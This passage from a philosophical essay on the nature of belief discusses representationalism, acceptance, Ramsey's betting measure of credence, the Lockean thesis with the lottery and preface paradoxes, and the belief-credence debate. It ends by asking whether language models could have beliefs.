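Tacit beliefs, such as the belief that there are fewer than eleven planets, are a problem for this view. A person has endlessly many of them and could not store a separate sentence for each.

Representationalists usually answer that a person stores a sentence meaning that there are eight planets and believes the rest only *implicitly*, because she can quickly derive it from what she has stored. Quickness is a matter of degree, so it will sometimes be unclear whether somebody has an implicit belief. For example, it is unclear whether a woman who adds 245 and 382 in three seconds already believed that the answer is 627. Ordinary usage doesn't settle that either, so this is a minor problem. A defender of inner maps may not need implicit beliefs here, since a map with eight planets on it already represents that there are fewer than eleven.

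Dennett gives a more difficult example. He heard a programmer say of a rival's chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But the program contained no rule about getting the queen out early, nor anything from which one could quickly derive such a rule.

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways in which a program could come to play like this. It might consider its least valuable pieces first and the queen only when no other move scores well. If its scoring gives too much weight to aggression, few opening moves will score well, and it will consider the queen too soon. Or its attempts to control the centre might be so poor that good opponents can draw the queen out, in which case, Cummins points out, getting the queen out early is the opponent's goal.

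Even if the programmer had written an instruction to bring the queen out early, Cummins argues, the program wouldn't believe that it should. It would only carry out the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. By contrast, the program represents the positions of the pieces and reasons from them. For Cummins, a belief must involve a representation that the system can use as a premise in reasoning and assess against evidence.

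These requirements explain why the planets and the queen seem so different. Someone who has never thought about whether there are fewer than eleven planets can do so when asked, and can then argue from the answer. The chess program can't consider whether it brings its queen out too early, even if it loses a hundred games by doing so. If a human player were surprised when a friend pointed out that she always does this, we would likewise say that until then she had a habit rather than an opinion.

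A representationalist could instead accept that the program has an implicit belief because it plays as if it had one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this may turn representationalism into dispositionalism or interpretationism, since the pattern of behaviour would then be enough for belief. Cummins's answer is better for the representationalist, although it means some useful descriptions of what a system "thinks" aren't literally true.

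### Imagining, accepting and professing

Sam can imagine that the bridge is closed and infer that the ferry would be full, so using a representation in reasoning isn't enough to make it a belief. His imagining differs from a belief in its other causes and effects. He can start it whenever he likes, without evidence, and it doesn't combine with his desire to reach the coast to make him turn round. Similarly, a child who pretends that a lump of mud is a pie may offer someone a slice, but she won't eat it when hungry. The difference doesn't depend on how vivid the imagining is, so it doesn't raise Hume's difficulty with poetry, which can give us vivid ideas that we don't believe.

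Accepting something is more like believing it, because acceptance does guide what people do. Bas van Fraassen argued that scientists often accept a theory as a basis for their research without believing that it is literally true. Michael Bratman described the opposite case, in which a man may believe that his ladder is stable but not accept that it is until he has checked it, because a fall would be so serious. Acceptance is usually more voluntary than belief, and people accept things for a particular purpose. Sam could therefore earn some money by accepting, when planning the journey, that the bridge is closed, but he still wouldn't believe it.

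These examples show that we can't tell whether a state is a belief from its influence on one decision. A belief should be available for many purposes, but the scientist relies on her theory in the laboratory and may set it aside when a friend asks her what the world is really like. The ladder example is a less clear case. Until he has checked the ladder, the man's desire not to fall may outweigh his desire to climb. If so, the ordinary way that beliefs and desires produce intentions explains his caution without any separate attitude.

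Neil Van Leeuwen uses functional roles to divide belief into two kinds. *Factual beliefs*, such as the belief that class is at 2 p.m., guide everyday actions, which tend to succeed when the beliefs are true. *Religious credences*, such as the attitude many people have to the claim that God is a Trinity, express a person's membership of a group, and can do so whether or not they are true. ("Credence" here doesn't mean a degree of confidence.) In later work he calls the two kinds "mundane" and "groupish" belief, and gives the claim that the Earth is flat as a typical content of groupish belief. If he is right, Hume had some reason to doubt that people who profess to believe in eternal life really do.

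Part of the case for the division is that religious and political convictions often seem to resist evidence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports an objection based on work by Carolina Flores and Grace Helton. People may be able to respond to evidence against these convictions even if something else, such as the wish to protect their self-image, usually stops them. Similarly, a glass wrapped in foam is still fragile even though it doesn't break when someone drops it. The objection is a good one, but it needs some evidence of what people do when the obstacle is removed. People who no longer need a group's approval might start to weigh the evidence they had ignored, or they might just lose interest in the question. Some religious convictions also guide actions with serious practical consequences. A patient who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds may be expressing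 her membership of a group, but she is also risking her life on what she thinks God requires.

### Perhaps nothing plays the role

If "belief" means whatever plays a certain role, there may turn out to be no beliefs, just as the detective's "X" names nobody if his whole story is false. Lewis accepted this consequence. In his view, the names of our mental states either all name something or all name nothing, and they name nothing unless most of the platitudes about mental states are at least roughly true.

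Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that beliefs probably don't exist. He regarded our everyday understanding of the mind as a theory that predates science, and he expected neuroscience to replace it. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and they later discovered that there was no such substance, rather than that phlogiston was really oxygen. Churchland thought we might learn the same about beliefs, even if we kept using the word for convenience, as we still speak of the sun going down.

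The main reply to Churchland is that explaining what people do by their beliefs works very well, as it did with Heddy and the hurricane. Success doesn't prove that a theory is true, since astronomers made good predictions with celestial spheres. But Lewis's method requires only that most of the platitudes be roughly right, so psychologists could correct many of them and still be talking about beliefs. Churchland needs to show that nothing in us comes close to playing the role of belief, and a neuroscience that didn't need the word "belief" wouldn't show that.

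### Hume and the governing principles of action

Hume's remark that belief makes ideas "the governing principles of all our actions" resembles the functionalist claim that beliefs guide action. His accounts of custom and the passions also cover other parts of belief's functional role. Everson, as we saw, even reads "force" and "vivacity" as functional terms.

But Hume also thought that a belief has these causes and effects because of the way it feels. Suppose the man's warning gave Ruth an idea that combined with her desires to make her turn the car round, but that felt no different from something she was merely imagining. A functionalist would say that she believed the bridge was closed. On the most natural reading of Hume, she wouldn't believe it, and he would be surprised that so faint an idea could move her. He had noticed much of the pattern that functionalists later used to define belief,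 but he saw it as a set of discoveries about a feeling he already knew from his own experience.

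## Is belief all or nothing, or a degree of confidence?

Functionalists usually list causal links that leave out how sure a believer is. Jessie, for example, is nearly certain of her tomato, a little less sure that her son is in school, and only speculating about Stalin. We talk as if belief were all or nothing when we say that Ruth believes the bridge is closed and Sam doesn't. But confidence comes in degrees, so we need to know how belief and confidence are related.

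In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, Frank Ramsey rejected the suggestion that people can feel how strongly they believe something. He thought it was observably false. The beliefs we hold most firmly often come with practically no feeling, because people don't feel strongly about what they take for granted. Ruth is surer that the road will bear the car's weight than that the bridge is closed, but if she has a feeling of conviction about either, it is about the bridge.

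This is a good objection to any theory that measures belief by the intensity of a feeling. Hume could answer that firmness grows with belief, and that a person can hold an idea very firmly without excitement. But introspection doesn't tell us whether we hold one idea twice as firmly as another. Ramsey wanted measurable degrees of belief, and he looked for them in what people choose.

### Measuring confidence by choices

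Ramsey proposed that the degree of a belief is roughly how far the believer is prepared to act on it. Bain had held something similar, but Ramsey also found a way to separate what people believe from what they want. His example was a traveller at a crossroads who thinks he knows the right road but isn't certain. He sets off along it and sees someone half a mile away across the fields who could give him directions. We can work out his confidence from the farthest he would walk to ask, if we know how much he dislikes the extra walk and how much he would mind being on the wrong road.

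The general method uses a person who doesn't mind which of two things she gets. One is *A* for certain. The other is a gamble that gives her *B* if a proposition *p* is true and *C* if it is false, where she prefers *B* to *C*. Let the letters also stand for how much she values each outcome, and let *x* be her degree of belief in *p*. If she values the gamble by weighting its outcomes by her confidence, then

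*A* = *xB* + (1 − *x*)*C*, and so *x* = (*A* − *C*)/(*B* − *C*).

Suppose Sam gives crossing the bridge a value of 10 and having to turn back at a barrier a value of 2. An hour's detour is worth 6 to him, so he prefers to drive on. We then ask him to imagine shorter detours until he finds one that is just as good as driving on, which he values at 8. His degree of belief that the bridge is open is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.75, and his degree of belief that it is closed is 0.25. Ruth gives crossing and turning back the same values as Sam does, but for her even a very long detour, worth only 2.4, is just as good as driving on. Her degree of belief that the bridge is open is (2.4 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.05, and her degree of belief that it is closed is 0.95.

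Ramsey had to find these units of value without already knowing what people believed. He began with something like a coin toss whose result doesn't matter to the person in itself. If she prefers *B* to *C*, but doesn't mind whether she gets *B* on heads and *C* on tails or the other way round, she must think heads and tails equally likely. Ramsey could then use the coin to measure value. If she is indifferent between getting *A* for certain and getting *B* on heads and *C* on tails, the value of *A* lies halfway between the values of *B* and *C*. Repeating this gives a scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary, like a thermometer's. Sam's degree of belief doesn't depend on them, and would still be 0.75 if we added 100 to all Sam's values or doubled them.

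The method assumes that people choose by weighting values in this way, and many don't. If Sam hates uncertainty, he might accept a detour worth only 7, and the formula would make him look less confident of the bridge than he is. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up his psychological reading of probability and instead treated probability as a condition of consistency within the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

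*Truth and Probability* already contained an argument that consistent credences obey the laws of probability. Suppose Ruth's sister has a credence of 0.6 that her team will win on Saturday and a credence of 0.5 that it won't. If she values bets accordingly, she will think £60 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the team wins, and £50 a fair price for one that pays £100 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells her both tickets takes £110 and pays out £100 whatever happens, so she loses £10. If her credences were 0.6 and 0.3, he could buy the same two tickets from her for £90, and she would owe him £100. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*. She can avoid both losses only if her two credences add up to 1, as the laws of probability require.

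She could refuse to bet. Defenders of the argument answer that the loss only reveals a mistake she has already made, because she values the two tickets together at £110 when they are worth £100. That seems a fair description of her mistake, and it is some reason to think that credences *should* obey the laws of probability, but it doesn't show that people's credences do. An account of what confidence is has to cover the sister too, since she is more confident that her team will win than that it won't, even though her numbers don't add up.

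Some philosophers have defined credence, or degree of confidence, in terms of betting. Buchak, in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* (2014), describes a proposal on which a person's credence in *p* is the number of dollars the person would pay, in ordinary circumstances, for a bet that yields $1 if *p* is true and nothing if it isn't. She adds that others regard dispositions to bet as only one part of credence's functional role.

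In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued against defining degrees of belief by the betting prices a person considers fair. They imagined a Zen monk who has opinions about the world but no preferences. No price for a bet would seem fair to him, because he doesn't care whether he wins, but he can still be surer of some things than of others. A more ordinary problem case is someone who thinks gambling is a sin and so won't bet on the sunrise, even though she doesn't doubt that the sun will rise.

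Offering a bet on a proposition can also change how likely the proposition is to be true. Suppose Ruth is 90 per cent sure that nobody will mention money at lunch. If her sister offers her a bet on it during lunch, somebody has mentioned money, so Ruth shouldn't pay anything for the bet. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, treat this as a fundamental difficulty. A person's credence in a proposition may differ from her credence that it would be true if she bet on it, so her betting rate doesn't always reveal her original credence.

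These objections defeat the definition, for much the same reason that Chisholm's umbrellas defeated the simple dispositional analysis of belief. But choices can still be evidence of confidence. Similarly, a thermometer is a good way to find out the temperature of water, even though its reading isn't the temperature itself and a cold thermometer slightly cools the water.

### How sure is sure enough?

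If people have credences, the simplest account of outright belief is that believing a proposition means having a credence in it at or above some threshold. Philosophers call this the Lockean thesis because they find hints of it in what John Locke wrote about probability and degrees of assent.

*The relationship between belief and credence* (Jackson, 2020), a review of the debate, separates two claims that often share the name and keeps it for only one of them. The first is that a belief just is a credence above the threshold. The second is only that a rational person believes whatever they are rationally confident enough of, which leaves open what a belief is. If belief is a credence of 0.99 or more, nobody could have a credence of 0.995 in something and fail to believe it. On the second claim, with the same threshold, somebody could do this, but it would be irrational.

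Choosing a threshold is hard. If it is 0.99, Ruth doesn't believe that the bridge is closed, even though she has turned the car round. If it is 0.9, she believes it, but Sam has no belief about the bridge. They have opposite beliefs only if the threshold is 0.75 or lower. Jackson says that the challenge for defenders of a fixed threshold is to find a figure that doesn't look arbitrary, and she mentions a proposal of about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. Other philosophers let the threshold vary with what is at stake. But then Ruth could stop believing that the bridge is closed just because a sick passenger got into the car, even if her confidence hadn't changed.

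A threshold of 1 is less arbitrary, and some philosophers accept it. They point out that when we reason from a belief, we usually treat it as simply true. But with this threshold, nobody could be more confident of one belief than of another. If Jessie believed both that she is eating a tomato and that her son is in school, she couldn't be surer of the tomato. On the usual theory of rational choice, she should also bet her house against a penny on anything she gives a credence of 1. Defenders reply that a credence of 1 isn't certainty and is less closely connected to betting, but this makes it less clear what the number measures.

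Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argue in *Belief is weak* that most philosophers set the standard for belief much too high. In the everyday sense, they argue, believing something only requires thinking it likely, while asserting it requires something closer to complete confidence. It is natural to say "I think the bridge is closed, but I'm not sure", but rather odd to say "The bridge is closed, but I'm not sure". According to Jackson, they also argue that the confidence needed for belief may sometimes be below 0.5. If a horse has a 40 per cent chance of winning a race and its nine rivals share the rest, someone may well say, "I think it will win".

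Part of the evidence for the weak view of belief comes from how we use "not". "Sam doesn't think the bridge is closed" normally means that he thinks it is open, but "Sam isn't certain the bridge is closed" doesn't mean that he is certain it's open. Clarke, in *Strong Belief is Ordinary* (2022), replies that several other English expressions for attributing belief fail the tests that "think" and "believe" seem to pass. So even if those two verbs refer to something weak, we may also have an ordinary concept of a stronger attitude. *A Puzzle About Weak Belief* objects on different grounds, arguing that defenders of the weak view have difficulty applying their usual method consistently to beliefs in conditionals.

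Clarke seems right that the verbs can show only so much. "Think" may cover both Sam's hunch and Ruth's settled view, but the two could still be different states of mind. The weak view does, however, explain why it sounds natural to say that Sam, with a credence of only 0.75, thinks the bridge is open. It also suggests that part of the disagreement about thresholds is over a word that people use more strictly on some occasions than on others.

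### A thousand tickets and a thousand claims

Wherever the threshold is, combining your beliefs can lead to a contradiction. Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. You should be 0.999 confident that ticket 1 will lose, so on the Lockean thesis you should believe that it will. The same reasoning applies to every other ticket. But if you should believe each of several things, it seems that you should believe them all together. You would then believe that every ticket will lose, while also believing, correctly, that one will win.

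The thesis itself doesn't allow that last belief, since the probability that all the tickets lose is zero. It also limits how far you can combine beliefs. The probability that the first ten tickets all lose is 0.99, which just reaches the threshold. For the first eleven it is 0.989, so you shouldn't believe that they will all lose, even though you should believe it of each one. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. As Buchak points out, a threshold *t* leads to the paradox in any fair lottery with more than 1/(1 − *t*) tickets. That is more than 100 tickets for a threshold of 0.99, and more than 10,000 for 0.9999.

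Many philosophers reply that you should believe only that ticket 1 will very probably lose, not that it will lose. That fits how people behave, since they usually keep their tickets until the draw. If these philosophers are right, a high credence isn't enough for rational belief.

The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, is harder to answer in this way. A historian has written a book that makes 1,000 claims, and she is 0.995 confident of each. If the claims are independent, the probability that they are all true is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.007. So she should be about 0.993 confident that the book contains at least one mistake, and she apologises for it in the preface. With a threshold of 0.99, she believes every claim and also believes that at least one of them is false.

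We can't easily say that the historian doesn't believe her claims, because she has researched each one and is asserting them in print. Some philosophers say instead that she should believe that the whole book is true, although her credence in this is under 1 per cent. That keeps the rule about joining beliefs, but it makes it hard to see why she would write the apology or ask her publisher to allow for corrections.

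More plausibly, the rule has exceptions, as many Lockeans think, and the historian can reasonably have beliefs that can't all be true. The rule is still useful in short arguments. Ruth concludes that the ferry will be full because she believes the bridge is closed and the ferry fills up whenever the bridge is closed. If she were 0.99 confident of each premise, she should be at least 0.98 confident of the conclusion, because each premise adds at most 0.01 to the chance of error. With a thousand premises, these small risks may add up until almost no confidence is left. A Lockean can therefore explain why joining beliefs nearly always works and why it fails for the historian.

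### Confidence that survives new suppositions

In *The Stability of Belief* (2017), Hannes Leitgeb wants to keep the rule. On his theory, a rational person believes a proposition if and only if they assign it a stably high credence. He has called a version of this the Humean thesis, which recalls Loeb's reading of Hume, on which beliefs are steady dispositions. But Leitgeb's stability is a property of a numerical credence, which can be stable in his sense without feeling like anything.

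Leitgeb's *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* gives the exact definition. Let *P*(*X* | *Y*) be the probability of *X* on the supposition that *Y* is true. Then *X* is stable, relative to a number *r*, if

*P*(*X* | *Y*) > *r*

for every *Y* that is compatible with *X* and has a probability above zero. If *r* is 1/2 and there are finitely many possibilities, there is an easy way to check this. Each possibility in which *X* is true (leaving aside any with no probability) must be more likely than all the possibilities in which *X* is false put together. Only the proposition that sums up everything a person believes has to be stable, and she then believes whatever follows from it.

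In the lottery, "Ticket 1 will lose" is true in 999 equally likely possibilities and false in one that is just as likely, so it fails this test. You can also see this by supposing that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2, which lowers your credence that ticket 1 will lose from 0.999 to 0.5. Any more specific claim that implies ticket 1 will lose, such as that the winner is one of tickets 2 to 500, fails too. Leitgeb's rational person therefore doesn't believe that ticket 1 will lose, if she is considering all 1,000 tickets separately. She believes that one of the tickets will win but doesn't believe of any particular ticket that it will lose, so her beliefs don't combine into a contradiction.

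The theory makes belief depend on which possibilities a person distinguishes. Ruth's credence of 0.95 that the bridge is closed is stable if she only asks whether it is closed or open. Suppose she also wonders when it would reopen if closed, and thinks each of the next twenty days is equally likely. Her 0.95 is divided into twenty parts of 0.0475, each smaller than the 0.05 she gives to the bridge being open. If she supposes that the bridge is either open now or due to reopen on the seventh day, her credence that it is closed falls to 0.0475/0.0975, or about 0.49. No more specific claim about the closure is stable either. So on Leitgeb's theory, she can no longer rationally believe that the bridge is closed, although she has learned nothing new and is as confident as before.

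Leitgeb accepts that belief depends on context in this way, and Jackson lists him among the philosophers who use context to keep beliefs consistent while allowing them to be joined. But most people would say that Ruth can wonder when the bridge will reopen and still believe it is closed. Hans Rott, in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life, and this example suggests why. People can nearly always ask for further details about something they believe, and not knowing those details shouldn't make them stop believing it.

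### Two buses and a stolen phone

Buchak's argument against the Lockean thesis compares two road accidents and doesn't depend on combining beliefs. In one, a blue bus hits a woman's car at night. She knows only that the bus was blue, but she can prove that the Blue Bus Company runs 80 per cent of the city's blue buses and the Red Bus Company runs the other 20 per cent. In the other accident, the bus is green, and two companies each run half of the green buses. An eyewitness says the bus belonged to the Green Bus Company, but in that light she is wrong a quarter of the time.

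It is reasonable to have a credence of 0.8 that the Blue Bus Company was responsible for the first accident, and 0.75 that the Green Bus Company was responsible for the second. A civil court requires only a "preponderance of the evidence", which lawyers usually take to mean more probable than not. Yet Buchak cites the legal scholar Fred Schauer's view that most courts would reject the claim against the Blue Bus Company because the evidence for it is merely statistical. She thinks the claim against the Green Bus Company could succeed. She likewise thinks we would believe that a Green Bus Company bus hit the car in the second case, but would have no clear belief about the Blue Bus Company in the first.

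No threshold can produce that result, because 0.8 meets any threshold that 0.75 meets. Letting the threshold vary with the stakes doesn't help, since the stakes are the same in both accidents. If 0.75 seems too low for belief, we can change the numbers so that the Blue Bus Company runs 95 per cent of the blue buses and the eyewitness is right 90 per cent of the time.

In Buchak's other example, you leave a seminar room to get a drink, and when you come back somebody has stolen your iPhone. Only Jake and Barbara were in the room, and you hardly know them. Suppose you also know that men are ten times more likely than women to steal iPhones. You should then be about 0.91 confident that Jake took it. But it would be wrong to conclude that he did and blame him, because you have no evidence about Jake in particular. Buchak argues that belief has a role in holding people responsible that credence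 can't play. It would be absurd to divide the blame in proportion to our confidence, giving Jake ten-elevenths and Barbara the rest.

Some Lockeans answer that we can rationally form beliefs from statistics alone. They have a point, since a passenger who knows only that nearly all flights land safely can rationally believe that hers will. Others say that bare statistics don't justify a high credence about Jake either. Perhaps we hold back because accusing him would be unfair, not because we lack sufficient grounds for belief. But many people also hesitate to believe that a lottery ticket will lose, and that belief is unfair to no one.

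The examples are about what a reasonable person would believe, but they bear on what belief is. If somebody can be 0.91 confident that Jake took the phone and still not believe that he did, then believing isn't just having a credence above 0.9. Buchak also mentions a difference that doesn't depend on statistics. If Ruth reaches the bridge after all and finds it open, she will think that she was wrong. Someone who had only thought it highly probable that the bridge was closed needn't think so, because she had allowed that it might be open.

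### Which attitude comes first?

The three main views of how belief and credence are related differ on where the degrees lie. None of them requires Hume's liveliness, since Jessie can be nearly certain about the tomato, or believe that something is very probable, without having a vivid idea.

On the *credence-first* view, belief comes in degrees. Jessie's three opinions are points on one scale, and "belief" names the upper part of it, much as "tall" names the upper part of the range of heights. Threshold views are of this kind. Some philosophers, including Richard Jeffrey, have been tempted to do without outright belief, which would make much of what people say about each other false. The lottery alone doesn't refute a credence-first view, because its defenders can say that reasonable people have some beliefs that can't all be true. Buchak's examples are a stronger objection, since they suggest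 that two people could be equally confident and only one of them believe.

On the *belief-first* view, believing is all or nothing, and the degrees are part of what a person believes. Moon and Jackson, in *Credence*, defend a version on which credences are a kind of belief. Ruth's credence of 0.95 that the bridge is closed is an outright belief that the bridge is 95 per cent likely to be closed. The way we use "probably" gives this view some support. "If the bridge is probably closed, we should ring the ferry" makes sense, so probability can be part of the content of a thought, just as Frege's argument showed that "not" can.

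However, it isn't obvious what "probable" means in these beliefs. It can't always mean a chance out in the world. Buchak describes someone who knows that a coin has either an 80 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of landing heads, and who has equal evidence for each. Her credence in heads should be 0.5, but she knows that the coin's chance of landing heads isn't 50 per cent. The belief also can't be about her own degree of confidence, since that is what the view is meant to explain. Jackson reports that the most plausible suggestion is *epistemic* probability, which is roughly how strongly the evidence supports something.

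That makes the belief rather sophisticated. A dog that hesitates between two doors seems more confident that its owner is behind one than behind the other, but it probably has no thoughts about how well the evidence supports either possibility. Moon and Jackson reply that animals and young children either have the relevant concept of probability or don't have credences. Neither option is very attractive. It would be simpler to say that the dog is more inclined to expect its owner at one door than at the other, and that people can also have beliefs about probabilities once they have learned to think about evidence.

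*Dualists* hold that people have both beliefs and credences, and that neither reduces to the other. On this view, Jessie has credences of different strengths and also outright believes some of the things she has credences in. Dualists can accept Buchak's examples at face value, but they disagree about how far belief and credence can vary independently. Jackson treats this as a further question in *On the Independence of Belief and Credence*, since belief and high credence might always occur together without being the same thing.

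In the 3:16 AM interview *Pascal's Wager*, Jackson describes a woman who has moved to a new country for a demanding job and lost touch with her family and friends. She has a low credence that they think ill of her, because she knows that her only evidence is their silence and that the move explains it. But she can't shake the belief that they do. If that description is right, someone can believe something while giving it a low credence. A credence-first philosopher would probably say that her confidence rises when she is lonely and falls when she considers the evidence. Schwitzgebel might say that she is between believing and not believing. The example is no clearer than the cases of Geraldine and Juliet, so it gives dualism only modest support.

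The main objection to dualism is that outright beliefs seem to serve no purpose. If we would act the same way on our beliefs as on our credences, we don't need the beliefs. If we would act differently, we should go by our credences. For example, suppose a man believes that nobody will steal his car, which is worth £20,000, but thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody will. If he acted on the belief alone, he wouldn't pay for insurance against theft. Given his credence, though, a premium of £300 looks reasonable, because his expected loss without insurance is £400. Most people would rightly buy the insurance at that price.

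Dualists answer that nobody could make every decision like that. A driver planning a journey might be slightly unsure about twenty things, such as whether the petrol gauge works and whether the hotel has kept her booking. If each could turn out in two ways, there are more than a million combinations to consider. She can plan only by treating most of these questions as settled. Julia Staffel, whose work Jackson discusses, argues that outright beliefs serve this purpose by letting people with limited minds rule out small possibilities of error. This is a good reason to think that people do more than track probabilities, but a weaker reason to think that they have a second basic kind of attitude, because treating a question as settled for the length of a journey looks a lot like Bratman's acceptance. If an insurance salesman asked the driver about her booking, she might stop treating it as settled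 without becoming less confident that her room was waiting.

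## On which accounts could a language model have beliefs?

Suppose Ruth's sister wants to drive to the coast to join her. She pastes the council's road notices into a chatbot, which tells her that the bridge is closed and suggests the ferry. She might well say that the chatbot thinks the bridge is closed. Whether that could be literally true depends on what believing is.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) describes how a language model, such as the one inside the chatbot, produces text. The system splits the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers of calculation. In each layer, a process called attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a further calculation works on each token's list separately. The last layer gives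 a probability for every token that might come next. The system picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The calculations depend on numbers called weights, which engineers set by training the model to predict the next token in an enormous number of passages. After each prediction, they adjust the weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. They then train the model further to give answers that people rate highly.

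### The next word and the truth

These probabilities are not degrees of belief. The philosopher David Chalmers (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Think?*, describes a model that reads "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" and gives "dog" a probability of more than 99 per cent. The figure reflects only how that sentence nearly always ends, not how confident the model is that a fox jumped over a dog.

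The table uses invented numbers to show how much the two can differ. In each case, the model has already read the council's notice that the bridge is closed.

| Text to continue | Invented probabilities for the next word |
|---|---|
| "According to the notice, the bridge is" | "closed" 0.55, "shut" 0.30, "currently" 0.12, "open" 0.03 |
| "Sam laughed at the notice. 'The bridge is" | "open" 0.80, "closed" 0.10, others 0.10 |
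| "Is the bridge closed? Answer yes or no." | "yes" 0.97, "no" 0.03 |
| "Is the bridge open? Answer yes or no." | "yes" 0.40, "no" 0.60 |

In the first row, "closed" gets only 0.55 because "shut" would fit equally well and "currently" could be followed by either. In the second, "open" is likely because Sam is the sort of character who would say so. The yes-or-no questions come closer to measuring confidence, since there are only two answers and each settles the matter. But 0.97 for "closed" and 0.40 for "open" add up to 1.37, when they should add up to 1. Perhaps the model's credences about the bridge are inconsistent, or perhaps its training has made "yes" more likely whatever the question. A model might still have credences, but we can't treat the probability of a word as a credence.

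### Could a model have lively ideas?

Hume defined a belief as a lively idea associated with a present impression, and a language model may not have impressions. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, places Hume in a long line of philosophers who thought that thinking depends on the senses. Hume held that nobody can form an idea of the taste of a pineapple without having tasted one. A model trained only on text has been trained on thousands of descriptions of pineapples, but on Hume's view these would give it no idea of the taste. Some models also take in pictures and sound, but these inputs give them impressions only if signals from a camera or microphone count as sensations.

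We could treat the council's notice as the model's impression. It comes from outside and changes what the chatbot says, much as the man's voice did for Ruth. Training is rather like custom. After many examples of flames and heat occurring together, the model passes from one to the other without retrieving any of those examples, just as Hume's traveller stops at the river without recalling any drownings. But for Hume, custom produces belief only when it starts from an impression. A model receives both a notice and a fairy tale as tokens, so this version of Hume's theory needs something else to distinguish them.

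Vivacity is also hard to find in a language model. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain that particular directions in the space of a model's numbers correspond to features of what it is processing, such as being about Michael Jordan. How far a token's list of numbers lies along such a direction reflects how salient the feature is at that point. Salience comes in degrees, as vivacity does, but a model writing a new chapter of *Dracula* should represent vampires very saliently, and nobody would conclude that it believes in them. Hume's counterexample from poetry raises the same problem.

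Hume's revised theory, on which belief is a peculiar feeling, avoids that problem. But on the most natural reading of Hume, a model that feels nothing believes nothing, even if it gives good advice about the ferry. Everson and Loeb read Hume's "force" or "steadiness" as a matter of what an idea does, so on their readings a model that feels nothing could still have beliefs.

### How much do feelings count?

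A dispositionalist would begin with what the chatbot tends to do. It would say that the bridge is closed, leave the bridge out of a route, correct the sister if she said it was open, and conclude that the ferry may be busy. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call dispositionalists "narrow" if, like Stalnaker and Marcus, they count only dispositions to act and think. "Wide" dispositionalists also count dispositions to have experiences. They argue that on the narrow view, even a simple program that learns by trial and error might have beliefs, if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goals.

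Stalnaker defines belief and desire together, so his version also requires the system to have wants. We could say that the chatbot wants to give useful answers. But if the sister asks it to write a story in which the bridge is open, it will describe cars crossing it. That needn't count against its believing that the bridge is closed if it says so again after the story, much as Sam would drop his performance once he was no longer paid.

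Schwitzgebel is the main wide dispositionalist. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, his account implies that a system without conscious experience could be at most a borderline believer. No single disposition is necessary on his account, so an unusually placid man could believe that there is beer in the fridge and feel no surprise at finding none. But a system that never felt anything would lack one of Schwitzgebel's three kinds of disposition for every belief it had. He usually excuses lapses that are due to special circumstances, and this system would lack those dispositions in all circumstances.

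Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that, as far as they know, he has never argued that a list with feelings on it explains belief better than a list of actions and inferences. They add that if aliens contacted us, we could plausibly learn that the aliens had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious. This is a fairly good argument, though a philosopher who ties belief to feeling could say that we would only be assuming the aliens had beliefs. Feelings did help us with the man in Moscow, who was disgusted by the purges he applauded, but his inferences would also have differed from his neighbour's, for instance about whether an arrested friend was guilty. If we could find out directly what someone infers, we'd rely less on their feelings to work out what they believe.

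### Beliefs and quasi-beliefs

Interpretationists can attribute beliefs to a model without knowing whether it feels anything. Goldstein and Lederman (2025), quoted in Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), say that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. If we suppose that the chatbot believes the bridge is closed and wants to help, we can predict that it will send a cyclist to the ferry as well, and that it will object to a plan to meet halfway across. In practice, nobody could make these predictions by tracing the model's billions of multiplications.

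*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) adds an argument from new names. A library can pass on what its authors meant without meaning anything itself. But suppose the sister asks a chatbot to invent a name for the temporary footbridge beside the closed one, and it starts writing about "Little Meg". No author in its training data used that name for that bridge. The name's reference to the footbridge is easier to explain if the chatbot intended it. Anyone who finds interpretationism at all plausible should therefore become somewhat more confident that models have beliefs and intentions. A sceptic could answer that the sister gives the name its reference when she accepts it, as she might with a name from a random generator.

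A common objection to interpretationism is that it makes beliefs too easy to have. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that the view attributes mental states to AI systems too freely. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, is broadly sympathetic to Dennett but grants that his account seems to make agency depend largely on the observer.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids this dispute with the term "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes that the bridge is closed if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes the bridge is closed. An interpretationist would say that such a system believes this, but Chalmers is only defining a term. The sister can ask whether the chatbot quasi-believes that the ferry takes cars, and use the answer to predict its advice, without settling whether the chatbot has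 a mind.

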